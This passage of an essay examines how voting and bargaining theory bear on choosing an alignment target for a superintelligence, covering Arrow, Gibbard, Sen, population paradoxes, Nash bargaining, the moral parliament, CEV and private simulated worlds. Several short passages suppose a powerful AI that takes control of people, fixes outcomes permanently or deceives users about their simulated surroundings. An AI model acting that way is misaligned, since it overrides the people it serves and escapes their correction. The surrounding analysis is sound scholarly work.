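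But after the draw, two of the three groups would still want to replace the result. The draw also has a one-third chance of choosing P, which leaves B with almost nothing. Because a single draw would decide the long-term future, the losing group could not expect its luck to even out, as people can when they draw lots for a parking space every week.

The second condition could be relaxed to let P tie with Q and Q tie with R even though P ranks above R. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if the other conditions hold, some set of parties must then have vetoes. The system ranks one option above another whenever all the parties in this set prefer it, and never does so if any of them prefers the reverse. If all three groups had vetoes, this would amount to the Pareto test, which can't choose among P, Q and R. CEV's requirement of broad agreement has much the same drawback.

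The first condition is easier to give up when people's preferences have a common pattern. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm. Each bear likes the porridge less the further it is from that bear's favourite temperature. When an odd number of voters have preferences like this along a single line, majorities never form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins.

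Learning can also remove a cycle. If C learns that it underrated Q, as in the earlier example where its utility for Q rose from 10 to 40, Q beats both P and R. The encyclopedia cites evidence that deliberation sometimes makes people's preferences more orderly. But better information won't remove every cycle. When three selfish parties divide a pie, two of them can always gain by outvoting the third. If everyone has a slice, any two can take the third's and share it. If one party has nothing, it can offer one of the others a larger share.

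### When parties gain by misreporting

A party can gain by lying about its ranking, just as A could by exaggerating its utility on the 0-to-1 scales. In the fixed-order vote that begins with P against Q, R wins if everyone votes honestly, and A gets 12. If A pretends to prefer Q to P, Q wins the first vote and then beats R, so A gets 40.

Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that this weakness is general, and Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same result. If a voting system has at least three possible outcomes, involves no chance and has no dictator, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

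Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes that the result can be derived from Arrow's theorem. If a party could swing the choice between P and Q just by moving R in its reported ranking, it would sometimes gain by lying about where it ranks R. A voting system in which nobody can ever gain by lying must therefore satisfy a form of the independence condition. One could use that system's choices to construct a ranking that met Arrow's other requirements, and that ranking would have to have a dictator.

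Using chance can remove the incentive to lie, but it can also exclude good compromises. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that if a procedure based on rankings never rewards lying and always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome, it must amount to picking a party at random and following its wishes. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a party's ranking matters only if the system picks that party. But suppose a compromise gives A 95, B 57 and C 33, while an equal draw among P, Q and R gives them about 51, 29 and 21 on average. All three would much prefer the compromise, but the system would never choose it because it is nobody's favourite.

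A superintelligence might infer what people want instead of asking them. Gibbard's 1973 theorem still applies if people can control the behaviour the system observes, because it covers any procedure in which the parties' actions determine the outcome. For example, if a system gave more electricity to households that used more, people could leave their heaters on to get a larger share. Hall and colleagues argue that measured quantities can't be misreported, though they also ask how well such measures match people's true costs. A meter would correctly record the heaters' consumption, but this wouldn't show that anybody needed the heat.

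A system that could read people's preferences directly would escape the theorem if people couldn't control what it found. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) similarly suggests that AI may not need to reward honesty. But a government might teach children to care intensely about its territorial claims, and the system would then find their preferences sincere. CEV might correct for this by working out what the children would want if they understood why they had been taught to care, but only if the extrapolation worked.

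The theorem also doesn't show how often voters can gain by lying. In the fixed-order vote, A needed to know how B and C would vote. A government with its own advanced AI could predict other people's votes much more easily than an ordinary person could, so a procedure that was hard to manipulate in general might still favour the powerful.

### Liberty and unanimous preferences

Amartya Sen found a conflict between respecting unanimous preferences and leaving people free to make personal choices. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists his three conditions. The procedure must handle every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous ones, and give each person the final say over at least one pair of options in their personal sphere.

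Sen's example concerns a prude, a man with lewd tastes, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each man has the final say over whether he reads the book, then nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, and the other man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it. These three judgements form a circle, so each outcome is worse than one of the others.

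If the system lets each man decide for himself, the prude will leave the book alone and the other man will read it, although both would prefer the reverse. Liberty seems worth this small loss, because the men give up only influence over each other's reading. They also share this preference for opposite reasons, like the people who wanted Mongin's bridge, though neither man needs to be wrong about the facts. The men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book, but somebody would have to enforce it.

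Under the theorem, a system can protect personal choices if it sometimes overrides unanimous preferences. But the parties may disagree about which choices are personal. Someone who runs a digital mind on their home computer might consider that private, while others might think the mind's interests make it everyone's concern.

### Choosing who will exist

Comparing people's gains perfectly wouldn't solve every problem of this kind. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that some attractive principles about populations can't all be true. As Eckersley states them, one set of four is:

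- **Quality:** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Inequality aversion:** For any well-off population, there is some larger number of badly-off people for which giving everyone the same intermediate level of welfare would be at least as good as having both groups. This holds even if the intermediate level is only just above that of the badly off.
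- **Egalitarian dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
- **Dominance addition:** Making everyone who exists better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.

All four apply when other things are equal. In the example below, a life at welfare level 100 is excellent, and lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living.

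| World | Population | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at 100 | At least as good as World 4, by quality |
| 2 | 1 million at 101 and 999 million at 1 | At least as good as World 1, by dominance addition |
| 3 | 1 billion at 2 | At least as good as World 2, by inequality aversion |
| 4 | 1 billion at 3 | Better than World 3, by egalitarian dominance |

The last three rows imply that World 4 is better than World 1, which contradicts the first row, where World 1 is at least as good as World 4. If 999 million badly-off people weren't enough for inequality aversion to apply, a larger number would be, and would lead to the same contradiction.

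A system that maximised total welfare would choose World 4, violating the quality condition. One that maximised average welfare would violate dominance addition by ranking World 2 far below World 1, because the average falls from 100 to 1.1. Starting from World 1, it would also prefer adding one person tortured to a level of −1,000 over adding a million people at 90, because the tortured person would leave the average above 99.99 while the million would lower it to 95.

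Eckersley argues that learning from people wouldn't help, because human supervisors who compared the worlds in pairs would reveal the same conflict. A superintelligence that could easily create digital minds might often face choices between such worlds.

### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Philosophers usually respond by arguing that we should accept one of the unattractive conclusions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of them into a system while people disagree so much about which to accept. He suggests using a partial ordering, in which one outcome can be better than another, equally good, or not comparable with it.

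He proves that the system must leave at least two of the conditions uncertain. Suppose it doubted only the quality condition, and therefore couldn't compare Worlds 1 and 4. The other three conditions would still imply that World 4 was better than World 3, World 3 at least as good as World 2, and World 2 at least as good as World 1. World 4 would then be better than World 1, so the system could compare them after all. The same argument works for any other single condition.

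The system could instead assign probabilities. Eckersley proves that if a cycle has n steps, at least one condition must have at least a 1/n probability of being violated. In a four-step cycle, no complete ranking of the worlds can satisfy all four conditions, so their probabilities of violation must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or higher.

A powerful system would still have to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask humans, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look for a clearly better option, or do more research. He admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing favours whichever world would have come about anyway. Asking humans gives the decision to people who already exist, although part of the question is whether other people should exist. A random choice might create a billion people, and nobody could undo it without killing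 them.

Treating incomparable options as equally good can also make things worse one step at a time. Suppose a system doubts quality and inequality aversion, and is revising its plans for a new settlement. It replaces World 4 with World 1, though it can't compare the two. It then moves to World 2, which is at least as good as World 1, and on to World 3, which it can't compare with World 2. No step looks like a mistake, but the system ends with a world it knows is worse than World 4. It could avoid this by remembering the plans it had passed over. Eckersley mentions this kind of record-keeping as a subject for further work.

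He also conjectures that a powerful system with uncertain goals would be less likely to take power from others. Uncertainty could make a system more cautious, but the uncertainty his theorems require may not be enough. A system unable to compare Worlds 1 and 4 could still be certain that World 4 was better than World 3, and might try to control people who would otherwise choose World 3.

### Whether the theorems make alignment impossible

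Arrow's theorem covers only procedures that use nothing but rankings and must work for every possible set of rankings. Some recent papers draw a much broader conclusion from it. For example, *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) cites Arrow in arguing that nobody can define society's best interest in a way that is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. But a weighted sum of comparable utilities, which uses more than rankings, is consistent and has no dictator. Group B may well call it unfair, but they would need a separate argument about fairness, because Arrow's theorem doesn't show that it is.

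Sornette and colleagues accept that human welfare has often risen without agreement on a common goal. They think slow institutions made this possible by giving societies time to live with contradictory aims, and they fear that advanced AI will remove those delays. The worry is reasonable, but it depends on how institutions cope with faster change, and Arrow's theorem has no bearing on that.

Habib and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a system has universal moral alignment only if it does nothing that any group finds unacceptable. They argue that disagreement makes this impossible. One disputed action isn't enough to prove that, because the groups might all accept a different action. If they accept no action in common, the impossibility follows from the definition alone, without Arrow's or Sen's theorem. This result doesn't count against a system that balances interests, because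 such a system needn't satisfy everyone in every case.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Eckersley to support the claim that human values don't define a unique target. That claim is better supported, since the four worlds show that even a single person's principles can conflict. Großmann thinks that aligning AI with principles chosen by a fair process is more plausible, but says this moves the problem to defining a fair process. Arrow's theorem can help there, because it shows that any process based on rankings must give up one of the five conditions, so designers can argue about which one.

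Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also treat voting theory as a way to expose flaws in existing methods and find better ones. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives procedures that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, provided that people's utilities have a suitably simple form.

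A system may also be able to avoid the worst outcomes without a complete ranking. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, much as Arbital does, that people who disagree about what makes a good future still largely agree that human extinction would be bad. Sornette and colleagues also recognise this shared aim, but rightly say that it doesn't show how to settle other conflicts.

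If Arrow's theorem showed that no AI could act for humanity, it would also show that no parliament could act for a country. The political scientist William Riker came close to concluding this about democracy, understood as government by the will of the people. But when majorities in a democracy form a cycle, the losers can often build a new majority and replace the policy they dislike. A superintelligence that permanently adopted P would take that chance away from B and C, who both prefer R. Arrow's theorem therefore gives designers a reason to be wary of making any result permanent, even one reached by a fair procedure.

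## Bargaining and voting between represented interests

A permanent result is easier to accept if every party agreed to it, or would have in a fair negotiation. Some proposals therefore have a system work out what bargain the parties would strike and carry it out. This method takes account of how strongly each party wants things, which rankings leave out, without requiring anyone to compare one party's gains with another's.

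### Nash's bargaining solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap possessions but have no money. If they can't agree, each keeps what he has. The outcome when bargaining fails is the disagreement point, and what one party gets in that outcome is its fallback.

Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60, and no other swap has a larger product. The rule needs no common unit for measuring the two parties' gains, because doubling all of Jack's numbers would double the product for every swap, and the same swap would still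 have the largest.

Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out as follows:

1. **Pareto optimality:** No available agreement is better for one party and worse for none.
2. **Symmetry:** If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they get equal utilities.
3. **Scale invariance:** Changing the zero point or unit of one party's scale doesn't change the agreement.
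4. **Contraction independence:** If some options turn out to be unavailable, but the agreed one remains and the disagreement point is the same, the agreement stands.

The proof assumes that the parties can agree to lotteries. Each party's scale can be set so that its fallback is 0 and the agreement with the highest product gives it 1. No available agreement can then give two parties more than 2 in total. If one gave them 3 and 0, for example, a 10% chance of it and a 90% chance of the original agreement would give them 1.2 and 0.9. The product would be 1.08, which is higher than the supposed maximum of 1. The available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set that includes every way of dividing a total of 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the parties to get 1 each from that set, and contraction independence requires the same result for the original, smaller set.

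The table applies the rule to the three-group example, without lotteries.

| Policy | All fallbacks at 0 | A's fallback at 39 |
|---|---:|---:|
| P | 100 × 2 × 18 = 3,600 | 61 × 2 × 18 = 2,196 |
| Q | 40 × 60 × 10 = 24,000 | 1 × 60 × 10 = 600 |
| R | 12 × 25 × 35 = 10,500 | A refuses |

If nobody gets anything without an agreement, Q wins easily, although adding utilities favoured P and the worst-off rule favoured R. But suppose A could secure 39 alone, perhaps because it had its own advanced AI. It would refuse R, which gives it only 12, and P would beat Q. B would then get 2 instead of 60 because A needs an agreement less, even though the policies and everybody's preferences are unchanged.

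Nash's proof doesn't apply to this table, because the proof assumes that lotteries over the options are also available. With all fallbacks at zero, a lottery with a 30% chance of P, a 50% chance of Q and a 20% chance of R would have a product of about 32,500, which is higher than the product for Q alone.

### What the product leaves out

Nash's solution deals with the utility monster much better than adding utilities does. If the monster and the 100 people must agree on how to share their 101 tonnes of food, and get none otherwise, the product of their gains is largest when everyone gets one tonne. The monster's larger gain per tonne multiplies that product by a thousand however the food is divided, so it doesn't affect the choice.

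Urgent need doesn't affect the choice either. If the burn victim and the person with a headache must agree on who gets the morphine, and neither gets it if they disagree, Nash's solution is to toss a coin.

The rule also tends to favour parties who are willing to take risks. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the country's tariff on European goods. If each side's utility changes in proportion to the tariff, they settle halfway between the lowest and highest possible rates. If the country is more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the rate falls to a third of the way up that range. Poor people are often cautious because they can't afford to lose, so a system that used this rule might give them less.

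A party that is indifferent between all outcomes causes a different problem, as Greaves notes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. Its gain is always zero, so the product of the parties' gains is zero for every outcome, and the rule can't choose between them. Designers could leave such a party out without harming it, but they would have to add that exception to the rule.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

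Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 10 units of utility however they like, and get nothing if they disagree. By symmetry, they get 5 each. They then learn that no agreement can give Bob more than 5. Under Nash's rule they still get 5 each, because that division is still available. Ann might object that Bob now gets the most he could, while she gets only half of what she could.

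Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution for two parties. Their rule first finds the most each party could get without pushing the other below its fallback. It then moves both parties the same fraction of the way from their fallbacks to those maximums, with the fraction as large as possible. Ann would get 6.67 and Bob 3.33, each two-thirds of their maximum.

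Bob could reply that he has lost 1.67 units because something he was never going to get is no longer available. Neither complaint seems decisive, and each party will back the rule that gives it more, so designers need some other reason to choose one rule over the other.

If the rule is extended to the three-group example, with lotteries allowed and fallbacks set at zero, each group gets about 53% of what its favourite policy offers. The lottery would have a 34% chance of P, 42% of Q and 24% of R. These equal shares depend on each party's best case, much as 0-to-1 scales do, so designers would have to decide which futures were possible before they could calculate them.

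### The moral parliament

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed a looser model of bargaining for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post, reproduces Bostrom's 2009 description. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A small group of delegates can give way on most issues in return for support on those it cares about most. Somebody who was 90% confident in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate some income to research on existential risks.

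Under ordinary majority voting, the egoist delegates could ignore the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as though each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call a vote decided by such a lottery "proportional chances voting". In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and would enjoy pork pie most and lentil curry least. The table shows which dishes each theory permits, for a parliament of 100 delegates.

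| Theory | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Pigs count but clams don't | 30 | No | Yes | No |
| All animals count | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |

If Kira followed the theory she thought most likely, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish with the highest chance of being permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

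However, this result depends on the delegates having more than one decision to make. The human-welfare delegates like curry least, so they would prefer any lottery among the three dishes to getting curry for certain. They would need something in return for giving up their votes for pork pie, such as support on a later decision, which Newberry and Ord allow. Without a deal, pork pie could win with 40 votes if the other 60 split evenly between linguine and curry.

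The expected lottery protects minorities because even a group with 10% of the votes appears to have a 10% chance of getting its way, which gives a majority a reason to offer it something. But this depends on the delegates not knowing how the vote really works. Newberry and Ord point out that real politicians would notice the deception, whereas designers can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. If the delegates represented real people, a majority that read the design could complain that its delegates had made concessions to avoid a risk that didn't exist.

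Extreme views also get less power in the parliament than they would if Kira weighted each theory's verdicts by its probability and added them up. Suppose she gave a 1% chance to a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. Insects are so numerous that this theory could dominate the total and determine most of her choices. In the parliament it would have one delegate in a hundred, however high the stakes were according to the theory.

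Because the parliament votes, it can produce cycles like the one among P, Q and R. Newberry and Ord add that a series of separate votes can lead to a combination of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another combination. Putting all of life's decisions into a single vote would prevent this. No human could work out the result of such a vote, but a superintelligence might come closer.

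### Nash bargaining between moral theories

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the voting with Nash's bargaining solution. The person should choose the act a that maximises the product of (u<sub>i</sub>(a) − d<sub>i</sub>)<sup>p<sub>i</sub></sup> over all the theories, where u<sub>i</sub>(a) is the value of a according to theory i, d<sub>i</sub> is the theory's fallback value and p<sub>i</sub> is its probability. A theory with a probability of 50% has the same influence as two identical versions of it with 20% and 30%, so splitting a theory in this way doesn't change which act the person should choose.

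The rule favours good compromises. Suppose one act scores 1 under the first of two theories and 0 under the second, another has the reverse scores, and a third scores 0.7 under both. If the fallback score is zero for both theories, the rule selects the third act whenever each theory has a probability between 30% and 70%.

But the result can depend on which decisions the person considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. In each cell below, the utilitarian value comes first.

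| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions separately, Nash's solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives both theories 0 on average. If she takes them together, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which gives both theories 9. She then follows each theory on the decision that matters more according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on grouping against the rule, because people can't consider all their decisions at once and have no natural way to group them. For a system that balances interests, it is a reason to negotiate over as many issues as possible together.

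With only one issue and two options, the parties may have nothing to trade. Greaves imagines someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. If the fallback is a lottery weighted by those probabilities, no act is better than this lottery under both theories, so Nash's solution is to eat meat with 90% probability. This result does not depend on how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

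Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the rule treats risk. Someone torn between two moral theories that favor different charities may want to split their money between the charities. If each theory values donations to its favored charity in proportion to the amount given, a split can be optimal under Nash's solution, but no better than a suitably weighted coin toss that gives one charity everything. Most people who want to split their donations would not be content with the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of adding up the theories' verdicts.

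### From moral theories to people

Yudkowsky suggested using Bostrom's moral parliament to combine people's wishes in CEV. Delegates would represent people instead of moral theories, and each person's share of influence would replace a theory's probability. The mathematics is the same, but the shares mean something different. A theory with 1% of the delegates gets little influence because it is probably false, whereas a person outnumbered 99 to 1 may need more protection because they are outnumbered. The shares would also need a rule for people who are copied, such as one fixed share divided among a person and all their copies.

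The disagreement point changes too. Moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and a philosopher can pick whichever disagreement point gives sensible results. People really can fail to agree, and what happens next may depend on who has the most money or weapons. Using that outcome as the disagreement point would encourage the powerful to take part but preserve their advantage, as would weights based on current influence.

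*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Thomas Cederborg, 2025) adds that people are much more likely than theories to be hostile to each other. Among billions of people, some want to hurt others, but it would be surprising if anyone took seriously a moral theory with the goal of hurting another moral theory.

Cederborg also shows how an unusual person could dominate a system that scaled everyone's utilities to equal variance and then added them. Bob wants one exact design for the AI that will succeed the current one, and considers every other design equally worthless. Most people would be nearly as happy with many designs other than their favourite. Because Bob's utility is concentrated on one option out of an enormous number, equalising variance would magnify it so much that he would outvote everyone else. Nash's solution is much safer in this case. If lotteries were available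 and everyone else agreed on a different design, it would give Bob about a one-in-eight-billion chance of getting his own.

### When a random party could become dictator

If delegates bargain as though the vote were a lottery, their disagreement point is a world in which a randomly chosen party gets its way. Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), describes a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates would vote for that punishment unless the others offered them something better than a small chance of getting it. The others might therefore agree to a lesser punishment for everyone, to avoid even a small risk of the worst one. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as a clever AI could think of something far worse.

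Bostrom's rule that the delegates shouldn't engage in blackmail wouldn't help here, because the fanatics want to carry out the punishment and would do so even if nobody offered them anything.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery gives the other 99% a 99% chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100. Its average value to them is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so they would do better to hand over the whole future in return for an outcome worth 0. Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

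The calculation shows how much the 99% would be willing to concede. How much they would have to concede depends on how the bargain divides the gains from agreement. Suppose that both sides value a share of the future in proportion to its size, and that the 1% value hell for everyone else as highly as having the whole future. If every person has equal influence, Nash's solution gives each side the value of its fallback plus a part of the total gain proportional to its share of the population, up to the value of the whole future.

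| If there is no agreement | Value to the 99% | Value to the 1% | Share of the future the 1% get |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody gets anything | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Random dictator, hell 100 times as bad | −0.01 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Random dictator, hell 9,900 times as bad | −98.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Each side's worst outcome, hell 100 times as bad | −100 | 0 | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, the 1% would double their share instead of taking everything. But the rule would reward people for how badly they wanted to hurt others. Their share grows with the severity of the hell they want, and a superintelligence might be able to create suffering far worse than anything in human experience.

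A defender of CEV might hope that extrapolation would remove such hatred, but it would have to remove nearly all of it. Even if only one person in a million still wanted hell for everyone else, the lottery would have negative expected value for the others once hell was more than about a million times as bad as heaven was good.

Removing the lottery would take away the fanatics' advantage, but it would also remove the protection for minorities. Cederborg imagines a united majority of 51% who would mildly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that always chooses an option that a majority prefers to every alternative would choose this outcome. In ordinary politics, the prospect of civil war would deter a majority that cared so little, but a superintelligence could carry out the persecution at no risk to them.

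### Other disagreement points

The last row of the table uses another fallback that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, each party's worst available outcome. This makes the problem worse, because hell becomes the other side's fallback for certain. Without lotteries, it also fails to choose among P, Q and R. Each policy is some group's worst, so one group's gain is always zero and all three products are zero. Adding an inferior policy that gave C nothing would lower C's fallback, and Q would win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest considering only Pareto-optimal options, which would prevent this. But hell would remain an option, because it is the fanatics' favourite outcome.

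A designer could instead use the status quo as the fallback. The fanatics aren't torturing everyone now, so their fallback would no longer include a chance of it. But well-off people would have high fallbacks and people in poverty low ones, and the bargain would preserve much of the difference. A's fallback of 39 had this effect in the three-group example.

Alternatively, each party's fallback could be what would happen if the system took no action. This differs from the status quo because the world would go on changing. If A was about to conquer B, B's fallback would be life under A's rule, and B would have to make concessions elsewhere to stay free. The system would also have to predict what would happen without it, and every party would have an incentive to dispute the prediction.

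Both of these disagreement points can leave the AI with no acceptable action if every party must do at least as well as its fallback. Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that anything a powerful AI did, including nothing, would make things worse for someone in a large population. Two fanatics who between them regarded everybody as a heretic could object to any improvement in anyone's life, so the requirement that protects people from hell would also prevent the AI from helping them.

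A veto on being harmed is meant to separate these two kinds of objection. In Cederborg's version, the system would ignore a preference about another person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the system considering it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would then not count, either in the disagreement point or as an objection to a better future. In Sen's example, the prude's wish to control what the other man reads would probably not count either, so each man would decide for himself what to read.

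This is the most promising of the repairs, but it depends on deciding which preferences are about other people. A wish to live in a devout community is partly about the neighbours. A slave-owner could describe emancipation as a loss of property, although the wish to own slaves is plainly about the slaves. The rule also protects only those whose wishes the system consults, so an artificial mind it did not consult could not veto its own mistreatment.

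A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested a different veto, under which the system would allow no outcome that included anyone who hadn't consented to being in it. Cederborg agreed that this would rule out some bad outcomes but doubted it was enough. The veto would also let one person block a future that everybody else wanted, unless the system could offer that person somewhere else to live.

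Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a disagreement point based on resources. Each moral theory receives a share of a person's money in proportion to its probability, and the share can be spent as the theory recommends or used in deals with other theories. In their example, Jane gives equal probability to a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating any. Without a deal, half her money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the effects would cancel out, so both theories would score 0. If she gives everything to a charity that supplies malaria nets, both theories score 3. The product of their scores rises from 0 to 9, and no other use of the money gives a higher product.

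Dividing resources among people in this way would give the fanatics 1% of the world's resources instead of a 1% chance of ruling it, so they could no longer threaten everyone else with hell. But they could use their share to create new people and torture them. If the other 99% cared about those victims as much as about themselves, the disagreement point would be worth 0.99 − 1.00 to them, as before. Dividing resources would therefore remove the fanatics' advantage only if people were also limited in what they could do with their shares.

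## Dividing the future between the parties

In the proposal by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, the parties divide resources only if they fail to make a deal. A designer could instead divide the resources from the start and let each party use its share as it likes. Suppose A, B and C in the three-group example have room to live apart, and each cares only about what happens where it lives. A can then live under P, B under Q and C under R. This gives them 100, 60 and 35, and no single policy does nearly as well for all three.

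If each group cares equally about the policy in every part of the world, putting a third of the world under each policy serves them no better than the equal draw among P, Q and R, which gave them about 51, 29 and 21. So the benefit of dividing the world depends on how much people care about what happens outside their own share.

### One simulated world per person

Yampolskiy proposes an extreme form of division as an alternative to merging everyone's values. Each person would live in a simulated universe that a superintelligence continually adjusts to suit them. They could be kings, slaves or villains, face dangers they found exciting, and undo choices they regretted. They could enter as software copies of themselves, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. A superintelligence would also serve as an "operating system" for the physical world, protecting the hardware and allocating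 it among the universes.

The plan relies on four premises:

1. People care mainly about their own surroundings.
2. They find life in a simulation acceptable.
3. A neutral system can allocate the hardware.
4. Nothing that happens inside a universe harms anyone.

Yampolskiy claims that the plan is better for everyone except those who want others to be less well served. That exception is too narrow. A campaigner against torture doesn't want anyone to be worse off, but a private universe without torture won't satisfy her if other universes contain it. Many people also want to be with particular real people. Yampolskiy would let users visit each other or share a universe, with a "divorce" option, and accepts that a shared universe would suit each of them less well. A couple who shared one would still have to merge their values, although that is much easier for two people than for eight billion,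 and either could leave.

Some people would hate knowing that their friends and achievements were simulated. Yampolskiy suggests making users forget this, to prevent a feeling that nothing outside their own minds is real. Somebody might agree to this beforehand, but once they had forgotten, they would have no reason to reconsider. And a person who wanted a real friend still wouldn't have one. People who refused to enter a simulation would still have to agree on how to run the physical world.

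Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy to run trillions of simulated universes. Even one trillion would provide 125 for each person alive today. But nobody can use that energy yet, and someone who wanted as many copies of themselves as possible could use up any amount. The system would therefore need a rule for the size of each share, which raises the earlier question of equal or unequal weights. This is a much simpler problem than merging everything people value, since a system can hand out equal shares without knowing what anybody wants.

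### Suffering in a private universe

The premise that nobody gets hurt is the hardest to defend. Yampolskiy assumes that the other inhabitants of a user's universe are "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but experience nothing. But they would have to fool the user for a lifetime, and Yudkowsky's worry that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person applies to them.

Suppose Max wants to rule a city of a million terrified subjects. If a good performance would satisfy him, the system could supply actors without minds. If he insists on real suffering, the system must refuse him, deceive him or create a million victims. Anyone who thinks digital minds have standing would say each victim is also entitled to a universe.

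Refusing is clearly the best of these options, but it means Max's universe isn't entirely his. The system would have to inspect what people did in private and hold everyone to one standard for which minds can suffer. People who disagree about whether a simulated pig feels pain would disagree about that standard. A ban on creating any mind that could suffer would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop people from having children in their universes.

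### Why a larger total makes sharing attractive

People who don't want to live in simulations might still agree to divide physical resources. The engineer Eric Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that they would be more willing to do so if AI vastly increased those resources. One party's gain is another's loss when resources are fixed, but if they are about to grow a thousandfold, each party can become far richer than it is now, and getting a substantial share matters much more than getting the largest one. A party that tried to take nearly everything would also provoke opposition, and perhaps a war that destroyed what it hoped to win.

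Suppose two parties hold 1 unit each, and the total then grows a millionfold, from 2 units to 2 million. They can share it equally or fight, in which case the loser keeps 1 unit and the winner takes the rest. The table compares a party that values every unit equally with one whose utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to it.

| What the party gets | Units | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
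|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its present holding | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the new stock | 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| All the new stock | 2,000,000 | 6.3 | 2,000,000 |

For the logarithmic party, half the stock provides 95% of the possible gain, so it would fight only if its chance of winning were above 95%. The linear party would fight if its chance were above 50%, or above 62.5% if the fight would destroy a fifth of the stock.

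The logarithmic party always wants the other half, because doubling its resources adds 0.3 to its utility however rich it is. But growth changes how much it would give up by fighting and losing, which is why Drexler says the argument works only if people face the whole expansion as one decision. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings. If the parties bargained over only the first, sharing would add 0.3 to the logarithmic party's utility and winning a fight would add 0.6, so it would fight whenever its odds of winning were better than even.

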